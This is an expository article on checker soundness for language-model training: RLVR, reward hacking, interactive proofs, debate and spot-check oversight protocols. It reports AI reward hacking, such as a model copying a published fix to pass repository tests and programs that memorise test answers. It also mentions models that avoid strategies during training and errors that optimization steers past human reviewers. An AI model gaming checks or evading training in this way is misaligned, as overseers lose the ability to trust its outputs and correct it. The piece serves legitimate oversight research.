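# Checkers that are accurate on average and checkers that stay sound when outputs are optimized against them

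## Two standards for a checker

A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work. Unit tests do this for programs, answer keys for exams, proof assistants for formal mathematics, and language models now do it for essays and medical advice. The producer of the work may be a person, a program or another language model. No checker with a demanding task is perfect, and engineers usually describe its quality as the percentage of ordinary outputs in a sample on which it agreed with careful judgment. Cryptographers use a stricter standard, which is how likely the checker is to accept wrong work when the producer is trying to get it accepted.

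The gap between these standards matters more now that AI developers train language models on the verdicts of automatic checkers. This training rewards any output the checker accepts, whether it is right or wrong. A checker's accuracy on outputs that weren't optimized against it may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the outputs that training produces.

Suppose a programming instructor asks for a function that sorts any list of numbers and grades each submission with twenty tests, each one a list and its sorted version. A submission passes if it gets all twenty right, even if it would fail on other lists. Sorting every list correctly is the intended criterion, V*, and the set of twenty tests is the checker, V. For a task x and an output y, V(x, y) is 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it rejects y, while V*(x, y) is 1 if y meets the intended criterion and 0 if it doesn't. *Delay,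 Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation for the training of language models, where V is used because V* is often impractical to run or does not exist as a runnable procedure.

V and V* can disagree in two directions. A student's function that crashes on the empty list passes if no test contains an empty list. This is a false positive, a wrong output that the checker accepts. Another student's function sorts perfectly but fails because it prints a stray space. This is a false negative, a correct output that the checker rejects. Both errors here involve honest outputs, meaning outputs that nobody shaped, by search or by training, to pass this particular checker. Suppose a third student gets hold of the tests and submits a function that stores the twenty answers and looks them up. It passes every time without sorting anything. The instructor would have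 no warning of this, even if the tests had agreed with a careful reading of the code on nearly every submission for years.

Whether a checker's verdict is wrong depends on the choice of V*. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that if a mathematics grader is supposed to reward valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. They also report that on one standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model doing the same job had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%.

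### What each definition ranges over

Average accuracy is the probability that V(x, y) = V*(x, y) when x comes from a fixed distribution of tasks and y comes from one fixed producer. It is easy to estimate by having someone competent label a thousand outputs and counting how often the checker agrees. But it depends on the producer as well as the checker. Gupta and Joshi report on a checker, working without a reference answer, whose rejection rate for wrong outputs fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing them got stronger. Nobody had attacked the checker, so presumably the stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot.

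Soundness error takes a maximum where accuracy takes an average. Fix a class of producers. Each producer in the class has, on each task, some probability of getting a wrong output accepted, and the soundness error is the largest of these probabilities. Worst-case soundness is a guarantee that this largest value stays below a stated bound, s. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, write it with the quantifiers in full: for every producer P and for all x and y, if y is wrong, then V accepts it with probability at most s. Their motivating case is a student who gets an answer from a language model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. The 90% is an average, and it gives him no assurance about the one answer in front of him. (There the average describes the model's answers, but the same logic applies to a checker's verdicts.)

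No sample of outputs can establish such a bound, since the sample may not include the worst producer in the class. Establishing the bound requires a proof about the checker. Without a proof, one can test the checker with an attacker, but a successful attack gives only a lower bound on the soundness error, and an attack may fail because the attacker was weak. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 checkers for robot behaviour and found three ways of validating them: measuring agreement with human labels, measuring the performance of a robot trained on the checker's scores, and searching for inputs where the score is wrong. Of these, only measuring agreement with labels puts the checker under no optimization pressure.

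A deterministic checker's soundness error is either 0 or 1, which its average accuracy does not show. The instructor's tests are deterministic, so the same program always gets the same verdict. If even one wrong program passes, a producer who knows that program succeeds every time, and the soundness error over the class of all producers is 1. It is 0 only if no wrong program passes. Values in between require the checker to use randomness that the producer cannot predict. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives an example in which a schedule must meet J requirements and the checker tests one of them, chosen at random from the complete list. A bad schedule breaks at least one requirement, so a correctly executed test catches it with probability at least 1/J, no matter who made the schedule or how. The organizer can use other questions to check whatever looks suspicious, because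 the guarantee does not depend on them.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a checker that rejects everything has a soundness error of 0. Definitions therefore also require completeness, which means that an honest producer can get correct outputs accepted.

How demanding soundness is depends on the class of producers it covers, so a claim that a checker is sound is incomplete unless it names the class. If the class contains a single ordinary producer, the soundness error on a task is the rate at which that producer gives a wrong output that the checker accepts. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) require a checker to be sound against every model of the same family as the honest producer, since those are the models whose answers people want to use. They settled in their experiments for a low false positive rate against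 limited amounts of optimization, because neural networks do not meet even that standard. The theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful and untrusted prover, uses far larger classes. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) distinguish computational soundness, which holds against cheating provers that run in polynomial time (roughly, with a feasible amount of computation), from statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computation.

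### One checker, several producers

Suppose a producer gets 80% of its tasks right, and a checker rejects 5% of correct outputs and accepts 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 800 are correct, and the checker accepts 760 of them. The other 200 are wrong, and the checker rejects 196 and accepts 4. It is right about 956 outputs, an accuracy of 95.6%. Of the 764 outputs it accepts, 760 (99.5%) are correct, so most people would be happy to rely on it.

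Now swap in a producer that can only make wrong outputs. On a single try it gets through 2% of the time. Oddly, the checker's accuracy goes up, to 98%, because rejection is now always the right verdict and the checker rejects 98% of the time. Yet everything it accepts is wrong. Let this producer try 200 times. If errors are independent from one try to the next, all 200 tries fail with probability 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so the producer gets a wrong output accepted with probability about 98%. Thirty-five tries already give it a better than even chance. (The same leak puts a ceiling on what an honest producer can gain by resampling until something passes.)

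Independence may not hold, though. The 2% may consist of outputs that share a pattern, just as the instructor's tests accept any program that stores the right twenty answers. A producer that has learned the pattern succeeds on every try, so the checker's accuracy on that producer's outputs is 0%, even though the checker's code hasn't changed.

*Odds Law* (2026) measures a checker by the rate at which it accepts correct outputs divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For the ordinary producer, this ratio is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by this ratio, from 4:1 to 190:1. The paper calls a checker robust only if the ratio stays above a set level greater than 1 against the worst-case producer. Once a producer has the pattern, the checker accepts all its wrong outputs and the ratio falls to 0.95, so acceptance is slight evidence that the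 output is wrong.

### How training turns a checker into a target

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In the older recipe for language models, the score came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, replaced that second model with an automatic check and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The reward was 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a script could test. The condition in the reward formula is "if correct", which is V*, but for the mathematics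 problems the program computed V by extracting a final answer and comparing it with an answer key.

According to Gupta and Joshi, RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models. A popular algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for one prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. Suppose the checker accepts two of eight outputs, one correct and one wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted output scores about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Training therefore reinforces the wrong output as strongly as the correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) argue more generally in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that RLVR maximizes the total probability of acceptance, regardless of how much of it comes from correct outputs and how much from accepted errors.

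Optimization pressure is the amount of search or training used to get a producer's outputs accepted. As it increases, the producer may become less like the one whose outputs were used to test the checker. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all the error rates in their survey came from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that these rates understate how often a model in training finds false positives it can exploit, though they know of no study that has measured this directly.

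Reward hacking is raising the reward a checker gives without doing better on the intended criterion. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own language model, describes a recurring form in coding tasks, where a model asked to repair a software repository obtains the published fix and bases its patch on it. The patch passes the tests and may even work, but the model has skipped the repair work that the task was meant to elicit.

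Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a true reward and its proxy hackable if the two rank some pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. Hackability, like soundness, is relative to a class, in this case a set of policies. A pair of rewards is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of the rewards is constant, but any finite set of policies has some less trivial unhackable pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since one reversed pair of policies is enough even if no training run would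 ever encounter it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more strictly, requiring that the proxy be reasonable to begin with and that the true reward end up below some threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition: the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition includes both standards, since the correlation, like average accuracy, concerns ordinary behaviour, and the failure appears only under the policy that maximizes the proxy.

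### Random and systematic errors

Whether a producer can learn to exploit a checker's errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given the true verdict, it depends on neither the task nor the output, as when a faulty grader flips one verdict in fifty at random. A producer can't learn to trigger or avoid such errors, so the false positive and false negative rates stay constant throughout training. An error is systematic if it depends on the task and the output. For example, the checker might accept any output that contains a certain word, or any number close enough to the correct one. The rates can then change during training, because the producer can learn to trigger or avoid the error.

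The direction of a checker's errors also matters. A checker that compares strings may reject 0.5 where the key has 1/2, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that such false negatives penalize a model for correct work. The model can often learn to write fractions the way the key does, though, and lose nothing by it. A systematic false positive is worse because once a model gets full reward for wrong work, the reward no longer pushes it to improve.

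Even so, some systematic false positives do no harm in training. Gupta and Joshi call one exploitable only when the producer can reach its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The lookup table that passes the sorting tests is exploitable if the model can read the test file. Otherwise, the model will essentially never guess all twenty lists, so training has nothing to reinforce. Even then, the checker's soundness error over all producers is still 1.

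## Interactive proofs: soundness against every prover

Since the mid-1980s, complexity theorists have designed checkers with provable bounds on their soundness error. In an interactive proof, a verifier with modest computing power questions a prover that may be lying, before accepting or rejecting its claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, presented this as a new definition of proof. Their verifier has to ask questions instead of just reading, and it runs a small risk of accepting a false statement, such as 1/2^n for a statement n bits long. László Babai published a similar system the same year, with King Arthur as the verifier and the magician Merlin as the prover. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes Merlin as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted".

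Completeness means that if the prover's claim is true, an honest prover (one that follows the designer's instructions) gets the verifier to accept with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability above a stated bound. This bound holds even for provers that have unlimited computing power and full access to the verifier's program, but not to the random choices the verifier has yet to make.

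To apply this to outputs, let the claim be "y is a correct answer to x", or V*(x, y) = 1. The producer hands over y, and then the producer, or some other program, defends it as the prover. The checker V is now a whole conversation with a verdict at the end. A model that has trained for a year on V's verdicts is just one more prover, and the soundness bound already covers it. (Some researchers train language models to play the prover, as a later section describes.)

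Many claims can be proved without interaction. To prove that a sudoku has a solution, the prover sends the solution and the verifier checks it, with no randomness and no error. NP is the class of problems whose true instances all have a short certificate of this kind. Interaction helps only when the prover can't predict the verifier's questions. If the verifier is deterministic, the prover can work out every question in advance and send the entire conversation as one message, so the verifier can still check only problems in NP.

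### A hidden coin toss

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. How to show that they are not isomorphic is less obvious, because there is no relabelling to send, and two graphs of 100 points have about 10^158 possible relabellings to rule out. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, is usually credited with the solution.

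A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are both graphs with six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours. The prover claims that the two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier privately tosses a coin to pick one of them, scrambles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover, who must say which graph the verifier picked. The claim is true, so an honest prover can always tell, because a scrambled hexagon is still a single loop.

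Now suppose the second graph is also a hexagon with its points numbered differently, so the claim is false. Scrambling either graph at random produces every possible numbering of a hexagon with the same probability. The graph the prover receives therefore carries no information about the coin, and any method of answering, even with unlimited computing power, is right with probability exactly 1/2.

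A soundness error of 1/2 is high, but the verifier can reduce it by repeating the game with a fresh coin flip and scrambling each time and accepting only if every answer is right. A cheating prover passes all 20 of 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, about one in a million. An honest prover still always passes, so repetition preserves completeness.

A producer under optimization pressure may get many attempts. If it makes N attempts of k rounds each, its chance of succeeding at least once is at most N/2^k. A million attempts have about a 61% chance of at least one success with 20 rounds, but less than a one-in-a-million chance with 40. The verifier can therefore offset a thousandfold increase in attempts by adding ten rounds. Practice doesn't improve a cheater's chances either, because past coin tosses don't help predict the next one.

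In this protocol the coin has to stay secret, since a prover who saw it would pass every time. Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that secrecy is not essential in general. They converted any protocol with secret coins into one where the prover sees each toss as it happens, adding two rounds. The prover still has to send its earlier messages before it sees the next toss.

Running a fixed deterministic checker 20 times has no such effect, because if the lookup table passes the instructor's tests once, it passes them every time. The probabilities multiply only if every wrong output has some chance of being rejected on each run, independent of the other runs.

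A language model that grades essays, with some randomness in its verdicts, falls in between. Suppose one bad essay passes the grader half the time and another passes 99% of the time. If the instructor requires 20 acceptances in a row, the first essay's chance of passing drops to about one in a million, but the second still passes 82% of the time. A good essay that the grader accepts 95% of the time now passes only 36% of the time. Repetition removes random errors but leaves systematic ones, and search and training would turn up essays like the second.

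### What a single prover can prove

IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs in which the verifier runs in polynomial time. In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found an algebraic method for building such proofs, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to show that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player wins a board game under perfect play, if the game ends within a reasonable number of moves. So a verifier that can't search every line of play can still check a prover's claim about the winner.

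The method turns logic into arithmetic. For example, the formula "a or b", where a and b are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), is true for three of the four assignments. The polynomial p(a, b) = a + b − ab agrees with the formula on 0s and 1s, but it is also defined for other numbers, such as a = 57. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101.

Suppose a cheating prover claims that four assignments make the formula true. The verifier asks for the sum of p over both values of b, as a polynomial in a. The true sum is a + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it has to send a different line, such as 2a + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point. The verifier picks a at random from the 101 possible values, and unless it picks that point, the prover must now defend a false claim about p at, say, a = 57. A second round treats b in the same way, after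 which the verifier can compute the last value of p itself. The cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 2/101, and a larger prime can make this probability as small as needed. A formula with 100 variables takes only 100 rounds, even though it has 2^100 assignments.

The equation also means that a verifier questioning one prover can check nothing outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can go through the tree of possible conversations and calculate how often the best possible prover would succeed.

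IP = PSPACE does not guarantee that the honest prover is practical, since it may need exponential time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's work is roughly proportional to the length of the input plus the computation's depth, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Soundness still holds against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. Someone who rents a server to run a large parallel computation could, in principle, check the result without redoing the work or trusting the server.

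### Provers with bounded computing power

All these bounds are statistical, so they hold even against provers with unlimited computing time. Cryptographers call a system an argument, rather than a proof, if its soundness is computational, meaning it holds only against polynomial-time provers. In *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020) illustrate the difference with a function f that shuffles all the strings of a given length and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A challenger picks a random string y of that length and asks for an x such that f(x) = y. A solver with unlimited time always finds x, while a polynomial-time solver has only a negligible chance.

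In an argument, conversations that would convince the verifier of a false claim may well exist, and security depends on their being hard to find. Arguments typically use a hash, a short fingerprint of a long table. The prover sends the fingerprint first, and the verifier then asks about entries in the table. Since there are far more tables than fingerprints, many tables share each fingerprint, and a prover that found two tables with the same fingerprint could switch between them after hearing the questions. The verifier relies on nobody being able to find such a pair.

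This reliance allows arguments to use much less communication. In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how to prove that a long certificate exists while sending only a short message in each of a few rounds. But the soundness of arguments is also more fragile. A standard technique for removing rounds from a protocol is safe when soundness is statistical. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam cite Hoeteck Wee's result that, under cryptographic assumptions, there is a four-round argument that loses its soundness when this technique removes a round.

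Computational soundness may be good enough for trained producers. A training run is itself a bounded computation, so the class of polynomial-time provers should include any model a developer can train, provided the hardness assumption is true and the designer chose a large enough fingerprint. Because the bound depends on how much computing the producer does, it can hold even for producers unlike those used to test the checker.

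### When the truth depends on a black box

These theorems apply to claims with an exact mathematical definition, which many tasks people want to give language models lack. Suppose a model drafts a contract of 10,000 clauses, and the contract is good if a competent lawyer would approve of it. No one can write the lawyer's judgment as a formula, so the only way to consult it is to ask her questions, which is expensive.

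Theorists model her as an oracle, a function that anyone in the protocol can query in a single step but nobody can look inside. A database or the web can also serve as an oracle. A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

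IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that if the oracle's answers are random, the equation fails with probability 1. The proof method breaks at the verifier's final step, which in the "a or b" example evaluates the polynomial at a point such as a = 57. If the formula includes an oracle query, the verifier needs the oracle's answer for inputs like 57, but an ordinary oracle, such as a database, only answers queries written in 0s and 1s.

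*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) rules out many of the other possible methods. ("ROM" is the random oracle model.) It proves that for any running time t, there are t-step computations with access to a random oracle that no verifier can check with substantially fewer than t queries of its own. This holds even if the verifier can interact with the prover and may err a third of the time, and even if soundness is only computational. So in the worst case, the verifier saves little or nothing by checking the computation instead of running it.

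Parity shows why. Suppose the question is whether the lawyer would reject an odd number of clauses. A prover can reverse the answer by lying about a single clause, and a verifier that spot-checks 100 of the 10,000 clauses finds the lie with probability 1%. To be reasonably safe, the verifier has to ask about nearly all of them. However, the theorem only rules out a method that works for every computation and a random oracle. Barbara and colleagues note that succinct arguments exist for certain oracles with more structure.

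### Debate

One way around the problem is to add a second prover who argues the other side, which AI researchers proposed in 2018 under the name "debate". With computationally unlimited debaters and a polynomial-time judge, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, and this result does relativize. A PSPACE question can be written as a game in which two players alternate moves. Each debater plays one side, and the judge only has to evaluate the final position, which an ordinary oracle query is enough to do.

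*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) made the honest debater's job feasible. In its simplest protocol, Alice claims that the contract is good and writes out every step of the evaluation, including what she predicts the lawyer would say about each clause. Bob disputes the claim and points to one step that he says is wrong. The verifier checks that step, asking the real lawyer at most one question however long the contract is, and Alice wins if the step is right. Bob can therefore win by pointing to a lie if Alice told one, but he cannot win if every step is right. The honest debater does at most slightly more work than the evaluation itself requires, even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

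Because lawyers disagree with each other, a second version lets the oracle's answers be random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice might predict that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in some study. If Bob objects, the verifier polls people to see whether the share is close to that. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority raises this. The number of human judgments is again constant, but it is huge. With the published protocol's numbers, a single disputed step takes around 20 million judgments, even when small errors about people's opinions don't grow at all during the computation. That figure could surely be much lower. The theorem is evidence about how the number of judgments scales, but no one could follow the protocol as published.

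The soundness condition is weaker in debate than in interactive proofs. If the claim is false, the verifier must reject it whatever strategy Alice uses, *provided that Bob plays honestly*. In a proof with one prover, only the verifier has to be honest. If Bob is lazy, incompetent or colluding with Alice, her false transcript goes unchallenged. This matters most after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without a human and trust Alice's output unless Bob objects, leaving him as the only safeguard.

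Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able models, at least one of them truthful. The requirement of equal ability applies less to the 2024 protocols, in which an honest debater with modest computing power beats a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. But Bob must still be able to carry out the whole evaluation and predict human judgments accurately, and training has to make him do both. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists this requirement on training among its key assumptions. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and the safety case requires some way to prevent that.

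Debaters may also be unable to find an error in a long argument without writing the whole argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that reaches its answer in steps that people can't judge directly. Suppose it takes 1,000 such steps, each of which would expand into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob points to one of the large steps and Alice expands only that one, the total is 2,000. But Alice can construct an argument in which exactly one large step is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false and still not know where to point, so he would have to expand every large step to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed prover-estimator debate to avoid this problem.

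### One prover and a spot check

In 2026, Chen and colleagues returned to the single-prover setting and found two assumptions that could replace the honest opponent, one about the computation and the other about the oracle.

A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For such computations, the cheapest protocol goes like this:

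1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a fingerprint of this table.
2. Using Kilian's method, the prover shows that the table behind the fingerprint leads the computation to accept. This step needs no oracle, because the answers are now ordinary data.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the real oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

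Soundness depends on the prover fixing its table before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Suppose ε is 1%, so the verifier asks 200 questions. If more than 1% of the table is false, all 200 draws miss the false entries with probability at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. If 1% or less is false, robustness ensures that the result is still right. Five independent runs, with 1,000 questions in all, reduce the 13% to about one in 23,000, plus a negligible chance that the prover breaks the fingerprint. A computation that consulted the oracle a million times would need the same number of questions.

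Soundness here is computational. Chen and colleagues also give versions with statistical soundness, which need more rounds of interaction. If some of the computation's queries depend on earlier answers, those versions also need more oracle queries, in proportion to the number of layers of dependence.

Their other condition is that the oracle be a low-degree polynomial. The computation then need not be robust, and the verifier asks the oracle only one question. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, and commits to both. As in the "a or b" example, two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. A single false answer therefore makes the prover's answer polynomial wrong at almost every point of the field, the finite number system used for the arithmetic, so the verifier almost always detects the error by checking one random point.

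### Does human judgment meet these conditions?

People seem unable to meet the low-degree condition, because the verifier's single question is at a random point of the field, which is almost never a question in any human language. A database is more promising, since a standard construction extends any table of 0s and 1s to a low-degree polynomial. But the value of that polynomial at a random point generally depends on every record, so someone trustworthy has to compute it from the whole database. Chen and colleagues present this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

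Robustness is easier to believe in. Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, a result that a few mistaken answers could overturn wouldn't mean much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point. A few wrong answers hardly change a population's average opinion, but a single wrong answer changes the parity, which is whether the number of people who said yes is odd or even, so hardly anyone would want to know the parity.

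The argument is weaker for the contract example that motivates both papers. A contract is good only if every clause is good, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. "Every clause is acceptable" is about as fragile as parity, because one false answer in 10,000 can change the verdict on a contract from bad to good. For this computation ε has to be below 1/10,000, so the protocol needs more than 20,000 questions, which is more work than having the lawyer read the contract.

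Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and going with the majority, but simple majority voting doesn't help here. Suppose eleven lawyers judge each clause, for 110,000 judgments in total. A cheating prover can concentrate its lies on the one bad clause, where six false entries are enough to reverse the majority. Only about 1 in 18,000 entries would then be false, and the verifier would have to ask some 37,000 questions. A cleverer kind of redundancy might do better, and Chen and colleagues list the formal study of redundancy as an open problem.

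Tasks seem robust when the answer depends on many judgments and no small number of them can decide it. Checking whether most of a long report's claims are well supported might qualify, but only if the designer can rule out a close vote, which a few judgments could swing. For a plain majority, though, the verifier needs no prover, since it could sample some claims and get judgments on them directly. The protocol is useful when a long computation lies between the judgments and the result, as in a statistical analysis of hundreds of studies that people have first screened for quality. Nobody has yet tested how many real oversight tasks are like this. The protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation to be done. For much open-ended work, people can roughly judge a result but couldn't write down the procedure that defines a correct one.

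Soundness in these protocols, as in debate, is relative to the oracle. The protocols keep the prover from misreporting what the lawyer would say, but if she is wrong about a clause, they enforce her mistake. In the terms of the previous section, the protocol can bring V very close to "what people would say if asked everything", but V* may be something else. Robustness gives some protection, since a computation that tolerates 1% of false answers also tolerates human mistakes, but those mistakes and the prover's lies together must not exceed 1%.

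Whether people's mistakes stay within such a limit depends on which questions they get. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that no one knows which ones. It proposes a debate in which Bob may rewrite the human answers to any set of questions making up at most ε of the total, so Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such set of errors. The post notes that this leaves open which questions count towards the total. If they are the questions people ordinarily face, a 1% error rate gives no assurance, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. One commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without an independent source of right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and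 expertise can supply better answers for some questions, and that otherwise developers might have to raise ε until the system stops being useful, then lower it slightly.

A single prover can still steer the questions. In Chen and colleagues' protocols, the computation determines the questions, but it runs on the output, which the producer wrote. A model that drafts contracts therefore chooses the clauses the lawyer is asked about. If training rewards it for approval, it may learn to write the kind of clauses she misreads. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in oversight schemes of this sort. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimization pressure will concentrate an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Spot checks don't help with such mistakes,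 because the lawyer would give the verifier the same wrong answer.

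## What selection and training do to a known error rate

Most checkers have no proven bound on their soundness error. At best, their users have measured the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct outputs the checker accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Fairly simple mathematics shows how much these rates can predict once a producer keeps only the outputs the checker accepts, or trains on its verdicts.

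### Resampling until something passes

The simplest way to use a checker is to let the producer try again until an output passes. Let p be the producer's success rate on a task, meaning the share of its outputs that are correct. A single try is correct and accepted with probability p·TPR, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)·FPR. The final output is the first one that passes, so it is correct with probability

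p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

Suppose 10% of outputs are correct (p = 0.1) and the checker accepts every correct output (TPR = 1) and 5% of incorrect ones (FPR = 0.05). Then 0.1/0.145, or 69%, of accepted outputs are correct, and the producer needs about seven tries on average to get one accepted. A larger budget only helps if nothing has passed yet, so the chance of ending with a correct output can't exceed 69% at any budget.

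Halving the FPR would raise the ceiling to 82%. False negatives mostly just increase the number of tries needed. With a checker that rejects half of the correct outputs and all of the wrong ones, this producer would need 20 tries on average, but the final output would always be correct. False negatives do more harm when there is no second try. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed software-repair data in which filtering single attempts through a language-model checker lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

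Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), when researchers hoped that cheap models could match expensive ones by resampling. For most models, they took 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger test suite as a stand-in for V*. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. A weak model can't catch up by resampling if the share of its accepted programs that are correct is lower than a strong model's accuracy on a single try. Many of the models they tested had this limit when compared with GPT-4o.

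They also found that the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts. Although each attempt is independent, easy tasks usually get an accepted program early, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks. In their model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves these 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves these 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. As a result, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it's best to stop after two attempts, even if computing is free.

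The ceiling formula therefore has to be applied to each task separately. In this example, applying it to the average success rate of 56% gives a ceiling of 84%, but calculating the ceilings for easy and hard tasks separately and then averaging them gives only 72%.

### Error rates that change with the producer

Iyengar repeated the HumanEval analysis with 17 models and found that the tests' FPR rises steeply with the strength of the producer. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured how many accepted programs are wrong, whereas the FPR measures how many wrong programs are accepted. A strong producer's mistakes pass more often, but it can still have a higher ceiling because it makes far fewer of them. For example, a producer that is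 right 90% of the time, with an FPR of 30%, has a ceiling of 97%, while one that is right 10% of the time, with an FPR of 1.5%, has a ceiling of 88%.

For checkers that give a score, the effect may be due to calibration. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker Llama model on 19 reward models, which are models trained to score outputs. At a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often on 16 of the 19. When the threshold was set separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often on only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. This adjustment can't be made to a fixed test suite, because it has no threshold.

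Taking a majority vote among several checkers doesn't reliably raise the ceiling either. Iyengar used eight language models to check answers to MATH-500 competition problems, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Replacing a single call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The ceiling depends on the ratio between these two rates, so voting lowers it when the rate for wrong answers grows by the larger factor, as it did here (5.2% against 2.6%). On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting reduced the acceptance of wrong answers and increased that of correct ones, adding 4.8 percentage points of accuracy with 64 samples per question. A forecast based on pooled error rates had put the gain at 10 points because it didn't account for how the checkers'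 accuracy varied with question difficulty.

### The strict end of the ROC curve

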